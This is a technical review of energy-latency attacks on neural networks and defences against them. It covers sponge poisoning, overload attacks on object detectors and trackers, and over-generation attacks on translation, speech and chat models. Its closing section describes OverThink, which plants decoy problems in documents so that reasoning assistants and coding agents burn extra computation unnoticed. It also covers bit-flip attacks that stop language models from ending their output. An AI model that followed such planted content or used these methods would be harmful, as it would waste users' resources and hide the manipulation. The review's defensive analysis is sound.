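The attacker in these results controlled 15% of the training updates, but controlling 5% worked almost as well. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and rose for the faces, so a customer who tests only accuracy would probably accept the model. Setting a maximum energy in the contract offers limited protection because the attacker can lower $\lambda$ to stay within it, and the customer can't easily know how much energy a clean model would have needed.

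The owner can try to repair a poisoned model by training it further with the sign of the energy term reversed. On the face data, this reduced VGG-16's energy use from 98% of the dense energy to 56%, below the clean model's 63%. On the traffic sign data, it reduced the same network's energy use only from 96% to 91%, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Cinà and colleagues found that a good repair takes about as much training as starting again.

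Te Lintelo and colleagues developed SkipSponge, an attack that needs no control over training. The attacker edits a finished model's biases, the constants that the network adds just before ReLU, so that fewer values fall below zero. This requires the model and less than 1% of the training data. In the same simulator, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, depending on the model and the data. Gu and colleagues also describe poisoning that raises energy use only when an input contains a hidden trigger, and a version for multi-exit networks that prevents early exits and makes each layer use more energy.

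### Tests on two phones

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoned versions of two small classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on real phones with two Qualcomm chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 and the older Snapdragon 845. Each phone started fully charged and classified images continuously, in flight mode with the screen dimmed. The table gives the drop in battery level. Its last column compares the energy used by poisoned and clean models, calculated as average power times running time from the paper's figures for the main part of each run.

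| Model | Chip | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Change in power × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 17–21% | −4% to +2% |
| MobileNetV3 | Snapdragon 845 | 16% | 18–19% | −0.4% to +0.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | 16% | 20% | −1% |
| MobileNetV2 | Snapdragon 845 | 14% | 16% | +1% |

The strongest attack on MobileNetV3 used 1.31 times as much energy on the newer chip when measured by battery level, but about 2% more when measured by power and time. The poisoned MobileNetV3 models drew more power on that chip but finished the same work sooner, in 32 to 34 minutes instead of 37, although extra computation should have made them slower. Slowdown from heat may have played a part.

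Wang and colleagues conclude that newer chips with better accelerators may be more vulnerable, but they draw no firm conclusion about the 845. Their evidence that phone accelerators skip zeros comes from a third chip, Samsung's Exynos 9820, which runs about three times as fast when 75% of a network's weights are zero. But weights stay the same for every input, and sponge poisoning targets activations, so it would not affect a chip that skips only zero weights.

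On present phones, the risk from attacks that reduce the number of zeros therefore looks small. Crafted images add a few percent to energy use in simulation. Poisoning adds up to 57% in simulation and between 0 and 31% on the phones tested, under a constant load that few apps create. Poisoning also requires a dishonest supplier and a chip that skips zero activations. Some chips do this, including a Samsung phone accelerator that Müller and Quiring cite, so a manufacturer has to check the particular chip. One way to check is to replace ReLU with the variant that te Lintelo and colleagues used and measure the energy per image. The model's answers may be wrong, but the measurement should be close to the maximum for that chip and model.

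### Spiking networks on event sensors

Spiking neural networks depend much more on inactivity to save energy. Each neuron adds up incoming signals and sends a pulse, or spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. On chips designed for these networks, a silent neuron causes almost no work. Spiking networks suit event sensors, such as cameras whose pixels report only changes in brightness.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) attacked three spiking networks that recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. It counted synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike travels along. Inputs crafted one at a time raised the count to 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6 times normal, and the networks gave the same answer as before on at least 98% of them. However, the attacker needed full knowledge of the network, and finding the best gesture input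 took four minutes on average on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow for a live sensor.

A fixed pattern, computed once and combined with every input, is more practical. An attacker might introduce it through a compromised sensor driver or a fixed light in the camera's view. The pattern raised the count to only 1.19, 1.24 and 1.09 times normal, but it also changed the answer on 9 to 27% of inputs, which an operator might notice.

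Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use by multiplying the operation counts by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for Intel's Loihi 1 chip, and left measurements on the chip to future work. They estimated that recognising a gesture takes 8.98 millijoules normally, 9.79 with the fixed pattern and 22.22 with an individually crafted input. These figures leave out static power, which the chip draws whether or not neurons fire, so the attacks probably raise total energy use by a smaller percentage. At one gesture a second, the fixed pattern would add about 7 watt-hours in a year, less than half a full charge of the 4,600 mAh phone battery that Wang and colleagues used in their tests. The percentage increase matters more for a small sensor. If the network were the sensor's only load, 9% more energy would shorten its battery life by about 8%.

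### Pruning as a defence

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the model's output. A removed weight requires no computation for any input, so an attacker who controls only the input can't restore that computation. Gu and colleagues cite a study of battery drain in IoT sensing devices in which pruning cut the energy overhead of an attack from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

A fourfold increase in energy use is well above the ceilings of the image classifiers described here. Lost zeros could explain it only if the model normally used at most a quarter of the energy it would use with no zeros to skip. Such models are possible, since te Lintelo and colleagues cite sparse networks that use less than a tenth of the energy of dense ones. An attacker can remove more of a saving when skipping zeros saves more energy to begin with, so the small increases for ordinary classifiers are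 a poor guide to very sparse models.

Pruning works less well when a supplier has tampered with the model itself. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which combines pruning with further training, against the SkipSponge attack. It worked only when they aimed it at the altered biases, and that sometimes ruined the model's performance.

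## Object detection and tracking on cameras and vehicle boards

On cameras that follow people or cars, a neural network first proposes boxes that may contain objects. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes boxes that overlap a better one, and a tracker matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames. The network usually performs the same number of operations on every frame, so much of the variation in work comes from NMS and tracking, which depend on how many boxes the network proposes.

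### How the work grows

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) drops the boxes with low scores, sorts the rest by score, keeps the most confident one and removes every box that overlaps it too much. It then repeats this with the most confident box left. $n$ candidates make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so 10 candidates make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

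The tracker keeps a pool of tracks, each recording the position and motion of one object. On every frame, it predicts where each tracked object should be, scores each track against each new detection and chooses the best overall matching. It starts a new track for each unmatched detection and keeps each unmatched track for a set number of frames, because the object may only be hidden.

The table shows how each step grows with the number of candidate boxes ($n$), detections left after NMS ($d$) and tracks ($m$). It combines an analysis of NMS from *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) with one of trackers from *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The last row comes from the survey by Gu and colleagues.

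| Step | Work grows with |
|---|---|
| Detector network | nothing (fixed for a given image size) |
| Dropping low-confidence boxes | $n$ |
| Sorting the rest | $n \log n$ |
| Comparing and removing boxes | $n^2$ |
| Predicting track positions | $m$ |
| Scoring tracks against detections | $m \times d$ |
| Choosing the best matching | up to the cube of the larger of $m$ and $d$ |

Chen and colleagues found that fixed overheads dominate the running time of NMS until the number of candidates passes a level that depends on the chip, so these formulas don't hold at small counts. Above that level, running time grows with the square of the count.

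### Phantom boxes

*Phantom Sponges* (2022) introduced an attack on NMS that uses one perturbation for many images. The perturbation makes the detector propose boxes where there is nothing, but the detector still finds most of the real objects. Overload, an attack by Chen and colleagues, only aims to raise the number of candidates that enter NMS, since that number largely determines the running time.

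The Overload attack was tested on a Jetson NX, a small NVIDIA board, with 1,000 photographs and the detector YOLOv5s. The original photograph with the median processing time had 28 candidate boxes and took 16.4 milliseconds. The crafted photograph with the median time had 24,000 candidates and took 217.8 milliseconds. The number of candidate pairs rose from 378 to about 288 million, but processing time rose only by a factor of 13. The attack could not have added many more candidates, because this model can propose at most 25,200 boxes at that image size.

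In a continuous stream, crafted images cut the small board's rate from 43.5 frames a second to 4.3. When only a quarter of the images were crafted, the rate fell to 12.3. Larger graphics processors slowed less, by a factor of about 3 to 6.

Overload requires full knowledge of the detector and ruins its accuracy. An attack that preserves more of the original detections, and so is harder to notice, has to produce fewer candidate boxes. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, a weaker version of the Phantom Sponges perturbation produced 9,000 candidates and preserved 77% of the original detections, while a stronger one produced 19,000 and preserved 18%. The weaker version creates less than a quarter as many pairs of candidates.

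An attacker can also target NMS without altering the image. Gu and colleagues describe a poisoned detector that slows down only when a trigger appears, and an attack that corrupts the model's parameters in memory. Flipping 31 bits added as much as 71.6 milliseconds of delay, an increase of 20.4 times.

### The EVADE evaluation

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, argue that latency attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) do little harm in realistic deployments and call them, in their current form, "just fantasy". They used their evaluation framework, EVADE, to test the four NMS attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats and three datasets.

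The attacks failed to transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model a camera runs. Perturbations meant to work on any image stopped working on images from another dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes.

The attacks still worked after conversion to other file formats. Overload also worked when the model's numbers were reduced to 8-bit integers, a common way to fit a model onto a small device. A manufacturer that sells the same, easily studied model in every camera can therefore take less comfort from the evaluation.

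Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with synthetic boxes and worked out how many boxes would exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could reach that number, because each model limits how many boxes it proposes. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's limit of 25,000 boxes was high enough to allow a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 kept the delay under 500 milliseconds.

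The finding on transfer is the more convincing one. The time budgets are generous for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues measured 217.8 milliseconds on the Jetson NX, which would also exceed the lower end of the range. The two studies may have used different NMS software or settings, and Gu and colleagues note that the original attack papers omitted several decisive settings. They also note that EVADE's conclusion about hardware is calculated from the synthetic timings, since Monteuuis and colleagues didn't time every attack on every platform.

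An operator can find the longest delay to plan for on a device by timing non-maximum suppression (NMS) on its board with as many boxes as the model can propose.

### Limits before and after suppression

Monteuuis and colleagues also tested three defences and found that each one removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after NMS. One defence lowered the `max_det` setting in the Ultralytics software, which many YOLO users run, from its default of 300 to 10. This reduced the number of boxes left under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, compared with 5 for benign images.

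Gu and colleagues explain that this count of returned boxes can't show whether NMS did less work. The software applies `max_det` after NMS has finished, so the count can't exceed 10 however much work NMS did. If 8,000 candidates enter NMS, they form about 32 million pairs, whether the software then returns 300 boxes or 10.

The `max_det` setting limits how many results leave NMS. Reducing the work of NMS requires a limit on the candidates that enter it. Ultralytics provides one, `max_nms`, but its default of 30,000 exceeds the number of boxes that YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can propose, so it never takes effect. A limit of 300 would leave at most 44,850 pairs of boxes to compare. Chen and colleagues warn that a strict limit may also drop real objects. This risk is greater during an attack, because the software admits the most confident candidates first and a phantom box can score higher than a real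 object.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the number of output boxes is a poor guide to running time. They changed the overlap rule so that NMS removed either nearly all the candidates or none. For the crafted image with the median time, NMS kept 550 boxes in a 200-millisecond run under the first rule and 24,381 boxes in a 245-millisecond run under the second. The second run kept 44 times as many boxes but took only 1.2 times as long.

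A cap on the detector's output limits what the next stage receives. With `max_det` at 10, the tracker gets at most 10 detections per frame, but it can still accumulate far more than 10 tracks because unmatched tracks stay in the pool.

### Filling the tracker's pool

SlowTrack, the attack designed by Ma and colleagues, exploits this accumulation. It makes phantom boxes appear where they match no existing track, so the tracker starts new ones. Later it makes boxes reappear in the same places, before the tracker would have deleted those tracks. If the detector emits at most $D$ boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for $R$ frames, the pool can grow to about $RD$ tracks. The tracker then has to score

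$$RD \times D = RD^2$$

pairs on each frame.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the detector outputs at most 5 boxes and the tracker keeps tracks for 4 frames. With two pedestrians in view, the tracker scores 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of tracks and boxes. Under attack, the pool grows to 5 × 4 = 20 tracks and the tracker scores 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, although the detector never exceeds its limit. A common configuration allows 500 boxes and keeps tracks for 30 frames, so the pool could reach 500 × 30 = 15,000 tracks.

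The test of the attack in that configuration used a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful NVIDIA board, with YOLOX-S as the detector and ByteTrack as the tracker. On a standard street video, the mean number of tracks in the pool grew from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds per frame, a factor of 43. The whole pipeline took only about 4.5 times as long, because the detector normally accounts for most of the time. Every attacked frame took longer than 50 milliseconds, while no benign frame did.

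The attack was similarly strong on five other videos, but on a seventh the pool grew by a factor of only 1.2 and the pipeline slowed by 6%. Ordinary differences between scenes affected the pool much less than the successful attacks did. Without an attack, the mean pool ranged from 9.6 tracks in the emptiest video to 41.5 in the most crowded.

These figures are for a powerful attacker who knew the detector and could change the images without any limit on how visible the changes were. The effect on the output was also obvious. The tracker reported 189,508 false boxes in 400 frames, and its score on MOTA fell from 57.57 to −1,544. MOTA is a standard accuracy measure that starts at 100 and subtracts points for missed objects, false ones and confused identities.

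Ma and colleagues had used fainter changes to the image, on desktop graphics cards. With one common combination of detector and tracker, SlowTrack raised the time per frame to 1,082 milliseconds, compared with 411 for Overload. They then fed delays of this kind into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The simulated car crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, in about 30% with delays from earlier attacks and in none without an attack. The tests covered only two traffic scenarios, with ten runs for each combination, and the delays came from a desktop card, so the 95% can't be read as a crash rate for real vehicles.

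The same team later tested the approach in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and an average pool of 1,918 tracks across several perception systems. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attacker used a projector to create the phantom objects.

### Detectors without suppression

Some newer detectors don't need NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to produce one box per object, and RT-DETR always returns 300 predictions. Their running time barely depends on how many objects they report. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), which mainly proposes retraining detectors to resist phantom boxes, also found no such dependence in RT-DETR's family of models.

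In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) show that the tracker behind such a detector is still vulnerable. They attacked all three models on a Jetson AGX Orin, using driving videos and one precomputed perturbation per detector. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the phantom detections slowed the tracker.

The slowdown depends on how much the attacker can change the image. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the pipeline with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. At 32 levels, which the paper treats as a stress test, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines. YOLOv10 with another tracker, OC-SORT, took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. The attacker had to know the model and alter the frames between the camera and the detector.

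RT-DETR's limit of 300 predictions gave little protection because it is far above what a street scene normally produces. In one test at 8 levels, its detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame, more than those of either YOLO model. The tracker took 2.22 times as long, but the whole pipeline took only 1.22 times as long because RT-DETR itself is slow.

An attack that slows a pipeline only slightly can still make it miss deadlines. The tracker BoT-SORT first corrects for camera movement, which takes the same time however many objects are in view. With YOLOv10 at 8 levels, the pipeline took 1.14 times as long as normal but missed 12% of its deadlines. With OC-SORT instead, it took 2.11 times as long and missed none. BoT-SORT left so little slack that the pipeline missed 7% of its deadlines even at 4 levels, where the attack barely slowed it.

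### Limits at the tracker's entrance

The simplest defence in the TrackFlood experiments is an admission cap between the detector and the tracker that passes on only the most confident detections. The table shows its effect with ByteTrack at 8 brightness levels. The third column gives the share of detections that the cap lets through on clean video, which shows how much the cap discards even without an attack.

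| Detector | Detections admitted per frame | Clean detections kept | Pipeline time under attack, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | no cap | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | no cap | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

This is a poor trade-off for RT-DETR. The strictest cap discards more than half of the clean detections to avoid an 8% delay that caused no missed deadlines. A cap would be easier to justify against the stronger attack, but these tests cover only the weaker one. Gu and colleagues also did not check how many of the lost detections were real objects, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

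A cap on detections per frame still lets tracks accumulate across frames. If the cap is 10 and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, an attacker can build up about 300 tracks.

### Limits inside the tracker

TrackShield places its limits inside the tracker and combines three controls. When the track counts look abnormal, it restricts how many new tracks may start in a frame. If the anomaly persists, it deletes tracks that are young, rarely matched or low in confidence. The third control is a hard admission cap that always applies, whether or not the monitor notices anything. It limits the tracks and detections that enter each of ByteTrack's three matching rounds. In the main test the limits were 24 tracks and 20 detections, then 4 and 19, then 2 and 4, for a total of

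$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

pairs per frame at most.

Gu and colleagues tested the controls separately and together against SlowTrack on the Orin. 99% of frames took no longer than the time in the fourth column.

| Condition | Mean pool (tracks) | Tracking time | Pipeline time, 99th percentile | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
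| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor-based controls only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, hard cap only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all three controls | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The hard cap alone removed most of the extra tracking time but left four frames in five over the 50-millisecond limit. It keeps excess tracks out of the matching without deleting them, and in the version tested many of them never expired. The pool of tracks therefore grew throughout the 300 measured frames, and so did the work of predicting and sorting them. A longer attack would probably have raised the average above the measured 12.62 milliseconds.

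On benign video, the full defence lowered the accuracy score from 57.57 to 56.51 and raised tracking time by about a third, to 4.35 milliseconds. Its monitor needs careful tuning, because a more sensitive setting deleted every new track on benign video and reduced the score to 17.43. The hard caps came from clean frames of the test video, which favours the defence. A camera in a new place would need its own recording to set the caps, and a crowd larger than any in that recording would exceed them.

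Under attack, the defended tracker ran on time and removed nearly all the false boxes, but it missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects, compared with 8,263 without the defence and 3,860 on benign video. This result is useful for a vehicle that can recognise the failure and switch to a fallback, such as another sensor or a controlled stop, but not for a security camera used only to report people.

The position of the cap also matters. Gu and colleagues also used TrackShield to protect a version of BoT-SORT that runs a second neural network on each detection to recognise objects by appearance. The attack raised its tracking time from 108.6 milliseconds to 26.65 seconds per frame, and TrackShield reduced it only to 10.94 seconds. The appearance network took about 10.85 seconds of that because it processes the detections before they reach the cap. The entrance cap from the TrackFlood experiments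 would limit this step too, because it acts before the tracker starts.

Neither defence has been tested against an attack designed to get around it. An attacker who knows about TrackShield can't force more than 564 pairs into the matching, but could target the steps that the cap doesn't cover or keep the anomaly below the monitor's threshold. Both defences also admit the detections with the highest confidence scores first, so high-scoring phantom boxes could leave no places for real objects.

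## Models that decide how much to write

Unlike an object detector, which can propose only as many boxes as its architecture allows, a language model has no built-in limit on the length of its answer, and that length largely determines how much time and energy it uses. The same is true of many models that translate text, transcribe speech or describe pictures.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

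*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model answers a prompt in two stages. First, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass and stores intermediate results for each. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another run through the whole network, which uses the stored results instead of processing the earlier text again. The answer ends when the model chooses an end symbol as the next token or when the answer reaches a limit the developer has configured.

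If the prompt has $P$ tokens and the answer has $N$, the time is approximately

$$T = \frac{P}{r} + \frac{N}{w}$$

where $r$ is the reading speed and $w$ the writing speed, both in tokens per second. Phones write much more slowly than they read. To write one token, a phone has to fetch nearly all of the model's weights from memory, whereas during reading one fetch serves many prompt tokens at once. Suppose the weights take up 3 gigabytes and the memory delivers 30 gigabytes a second. The phone then can't write more than 10 tokens a second, however fast its processor is, though it might read 200.

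| Prompt | Answer | Reading time | Writing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 50 tokens | 1 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| 2,000 tokens | 50 tokens | 10 s | 5 s | 15 s |
| 200 tokens | 500 tokens | 1 s | 50 s | 51 s |

At these speeds, the task takes 2.5 times as long if the prompt is ten times as long, and 8.5 times as long if the answer is ten times as long. An app can also check the length of a prompt before the model starts, but nobody knows the length of the answer until the model has written it.

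The formula slightly underestimates the time for long answers because the phone also has to fetch the stored results, which grow with every token and gradually slow down the writing.

### Sponge examples on text

Shumailov and colleagues crafted sponge examples that raised language models' energy use by up to 26 times and response time by up to 30 times in tests at a fixed input size.

The crafted texts increased both terms of the formula. They contained more tokens because a language model represents a familiar word as one or two tokens but breaks an unfamiliar string into many, so two texts with the same number of characters can differ greatly in the number of tokens. They also led to longer outputs. Even random strings used more energy than natural sentences, so an attacker can do some damage without searching for especially harmful inputs.

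The best-known result comes from a live cloud service, Microsoft's Azure translator. Shumailov and colleagues sent it texts of 50 characters, kept those that took longest and varied them over 50 rounds. They knew nothing about the model and measured only its response time. The slowest texts raised that time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

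That is a factor of 6,000, but the baseline may be unusually low. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that the service stored recent translations and returned them without running the model again. If the 1-millisecond response was stored, the factor compares a full translation with a lookup. The 6-second delay is a better guide to the harm because it doesn't depend on the baseline. The experiments also took about 200,000 queries, which an operator could notice.

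### Limits far above the normal length

Translation time is proportional to the length of the output, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note in their survey. In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 1,455 public translation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that 1,370 of them limited output to 500 to 600 tokens. None of the configuration files they collected set a maximum time.

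Normal translations are much shorter. In a collection of United Nations documents covering five language pairs, the median translation had 24 to 42 tokens, depending on the pair, and the longest had 180. The high limits exist mainly to stop a model that would otherwise never finish, and they have no effect on ordinary sentences.

The NMTSloth attack changes one to three characters or words in a sentence to make the end symbol less probable at each step. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three public translators with 1,000 sentences each. The table gives the average increases for the most effective kind of change, with three changes per sentence.

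| Translator | Token limit | Output tokens | Time on an ordinary processor | Time on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 512 | 40.2 times | 47.8 times | 29.5 times |
| T5 | 200 | 4.3 times | 4.8 times | 4.3 times |
| AllenAI | 200 | 2.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |

The large difference between the first row and the others says as much about the configuration as about the attack. If a normal output has $N_0$ tokens and the limit is $N_{\max}$, no input can raise the number of output tokens by more than

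$$\frac{N_{\max}}{N_0}$$

For H-NLP to reach a factor of 40 under a limit of 512 tokens, its normal translations must have averaged about 13 tokens or fewer. If they had averaged 42 tokens, the same attack could have reached a factor of at most 12. Gu and colleagues make this point about all attacks that run to the configured limit, and argue that the reported factor depends largely on the deployment.

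Chen and colleagues argue that a lower limit is impractical because normal lengths vary so much. For instance, a limit of 42 tokens would cut off about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian. A limit near the median would therefore be impractical, but a limit of 200 tokens would have cut off none of the translations in the five language pairs.

It is less clear how well small spelling changes work on newer models. Li and colleagues write that current ways of splitting text into tokens tolerate typing errors better and have largely removed the effect. But Gu and colleagues cite LLMEffiChecker, an extension of NMTSloth to large language models, which raised response time by 325 to 3,244% on average. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without testing the particular model.

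### The test on a phone

Chen and colleagues also ran T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, a phone with a 3,500 mAh battery. They had it translate one ordinary English sentence 300 times, then the same sentence with one extra character. Translating the ordinary sentence used less than 1% of the battery, while translating the altered one used 30%.

This is direct evidence that a longer output can drain a phone, but it comes from a single pair of sentences, and output length alone probably doesn't explain the 30-fold increase in energy use. The sentence has 29 words, and its translation would have had to grow to roughly 900 tokens to use 30 times as much energy. In the main tests, T5 stopped at 200 tokens and used at most 4.7 times its normal energy on an ordinary processor. The phone may have had a higher limit, or its battery gauge may have been too coarse to measure the ordinary sentence well. Chen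 and colleagues don't report the limit on the phone or the length of either translation.

In absolute terms, each altered sentence used about 0.1% of the phone's battery, so a single message does little harm and draining it would take about 1,000 translations. An app that automatically translates a busy group chat or a long web page is more exposed, because other people supply many sentences and the owner doesn't approve each one.

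### Speech recognition

Some speech recognisers produce a fixed number of outputs for a recording of a given length and then delete the unnecessary ones, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on what the speaker says. Others write the transcript token by token. In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) attacked three recognisers of this second kind by adding faint noise to recordings.

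On a standard set of English recordings, the Speech2Text model normally wrote 22 tokens in 0.22 seconds. With the crafted noise, it wrote 1,001 tokens, the configured limit, and took 8.7 seconds, 40 times as long. Whisper, a widely used recogniser whose smaller versions can run on phones, was much harder to slow. Its transcripts grew from 23 to 43 tokens, and it took 1.7 times as long.

The attacker needed full knowledge of the model and direct access to the audio file. Haque and colleagues didn't play the sounds through the air or run the models on a phone. Their method would work better for an attack sent as a voice message file than for one played through a loudspeaker.

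Speech output can grow in the same way. Gu and colleagues cite TTSlow, in which crafted text made a speech synthesiser take up to five times as long. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) extends the attack to models that take in and produce speech directly. Methods developed for text are hard to apply to speech, because text consists of separate symbols while sound varies continuously.

### Pictures and video

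A captioning model describes a picture token by token, so small changes to the picture can make the description longer. *NICGSlowDown* (2022) introduced an attack that exploits this. Gu and colleagues report that it made captioning take up to 5.8 times as long.

Vision-language models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, have the same weakness. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) tested four of them with slightly altered photographs. The average answer became 7.87 times as long on one set of photographs and 8.56 times on another. That attack used the models' internals. Gu and colleagues also describe VLMInferSlow, which needs only queries but made answers at most 2.3 times as long.

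When a model spends most of its time reading its input, an attack can increase the number of output tokens far more than the response time. VidDoS, an attack on models that answer questions about video, made the output more than 205 times longer but the response time only about 15 times longer. If both figures are for the same model, writing normally took about 7% of the time and reading the video took most of the rest. Normal answers were probably only a few words long, given how much the output grew.

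These tests cover only the models, so they don't show how a phone would behave. On a phone, an altered picture could arrive in a message or on a web page, and an app that automatically describes pictures for blind users would process it. The developer can estimate the longest delay from the app's token limit and how fast the phone generates text, without making an altered picture.

### Chat models and small open models

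The attacks on translators made the end symbol less probable. Gu and colleagues' Engorgio attack does the same to chat models. It made their answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long when the attacker knew the model. Prompts made on a base model also lengthened the answers of its customised versions, by 1.5 to 2.5 times. This matters for phones because many apps use adapted versions of the same few open models.

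In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked Phi-3, an open Microsoft model whose family includes a version small enough for a phone. They used only queries and the model's list of tokens. Their simpler method searched for prompts of three to seven tokens that led to long outputs. The stronger one trained a second network to write such prompts, and Phi-3 then reached its token budget in 46% of trials.

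The average output was 2.7 times the size of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. That ratio compares the output with the window rather than with a normal answer, so it isn't an amplification factor. Manu and colleagues gave Phi-3 bare text to continue, with no question or instructions. A continuation of a few unconnected words has no natural stopping point, so a chat app that adds its own instructions may behave differently. They measured outputs and response times, but not on a phone.

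An attacker who can alter the model doesn't need a special prompt. Gu and colleagues describe BitHydra, which changes one to four bits in a model's stored weights so that the model almost never produces the end symbol. Answers then continue until they reach whatever limit the surrounding software enforces. BitHydra worked on ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, the smallest of which could run on a recent phone.

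### Repetition loops without an attacker

A model can also fail to stop when the input is ordinary. It generates each token based on the text so far, so once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition can become the most probable continuation. The end symbol then stays improbable, and the model repeats the phrase until it reaches the limit.

Attackers can cause this deliberately. LoopLLM, another attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, uses prompts that start a loop. Its outputs reached more than 90% of the maximum length, compared with about 20% for attacks that only suppress the end symbol. A loop continues on its own once it starts, while the influence of a crafted prompt weakens as the answer grows.

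The speech tests by Haque and colleagues give some idea of how often a small model overruns without an attacker. On one of their three sets of unaltered recordings, at least one transcript ran to the 1,001-token limit and took 8.8 seconds. Transcripts on that set averaged 91 tokens, compared with 22 on the other two. If the transcripts that stayed under the limit also averaged 22 tokens, about 7% of the recordings would have had to reach it to bring the average to 91. The model probably produced the long transcripts by repeating itself, but Haque and colleagues report only the lengths, so this isn't certain.

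Ordinary noise had a similar effect. On another set, the longest transcript of a clean recording had 199 tokens. With random noise added, at least one transcript reached 1,001 tokens, and the average response time rose by half. A poor microphone or a windy street could therefore trigger the same failure as an attack. But noise shortened another model's transcripts on two of the three sets.

These overruns also distort comparisons by raising the average length of ordinary output. Attacked outputs were equally long on both sets, but the attack multiplied Speech2Text's average output by 45 on the first set and by only 11 on the set where some ordinary transcripts already reached the limit. Comparing medians would be less sensitive to a few very long transcripts.

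If a share $q$ of ordinary inputs runs to the limit, the average output is

$$(1-q)N_0 + qN_{\max}$$

If a model normally answers in 50 tokens but runs to its 2,000-token limit on 1% of inputs, its average answer is 69.5 tokens long, 39% longer than normal.

Developers often compress a model for a phone by storing each weight with fewer bits. This slightly changes the probability of every token, including the end symbol, so a model that stops reliably on a server may not do so after compression. Developers therefore have to measure the share $q$ on the compressed version with the app's own settings. A few thousand ordinary inputs would be enough to detect a failure rate of 1%.

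### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many services hide this working text from the user, but the model still has to produce it token by token. A short answer can therefore take a long time, and users can't judge from its length how much computation it required.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can lengthen a model's reasoning without ever contacting the model. The attacker places an unrelated problem in a web page or document that an assistant is likely to read. When a user asks an ordinary question about the document, the model works on the planted problem as well. The attack succeeds only if the answer to the user's question stays correct and doesn't mention the planted problem, because a strange answer would reveal the attack.

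The amplification factor for reasoning tokens reached 13 on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, and 46 on SQuAD, a set whose answers appear in the accompanying passages. SQuAD questions probably need little reasoning normally, which makes a high factor easier to reach. Gu and colleagues report that problems adapted to fit the surrounding document were less effective, with a factor of at most 7.8.

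The planted problem can be easy for people. In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, one kind of simple puzzle took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. A filter for advanced mathematics would therefore miss some of the problems that take the most tokens.

That comparison used the large models o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Kumar and colleagues found that newer generations of models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, so the problem persists in later models. The researchers also attacked coding agents, which read files and run programs on a user's behalf, and lengthened the agents' reasoning by up to 17 times.

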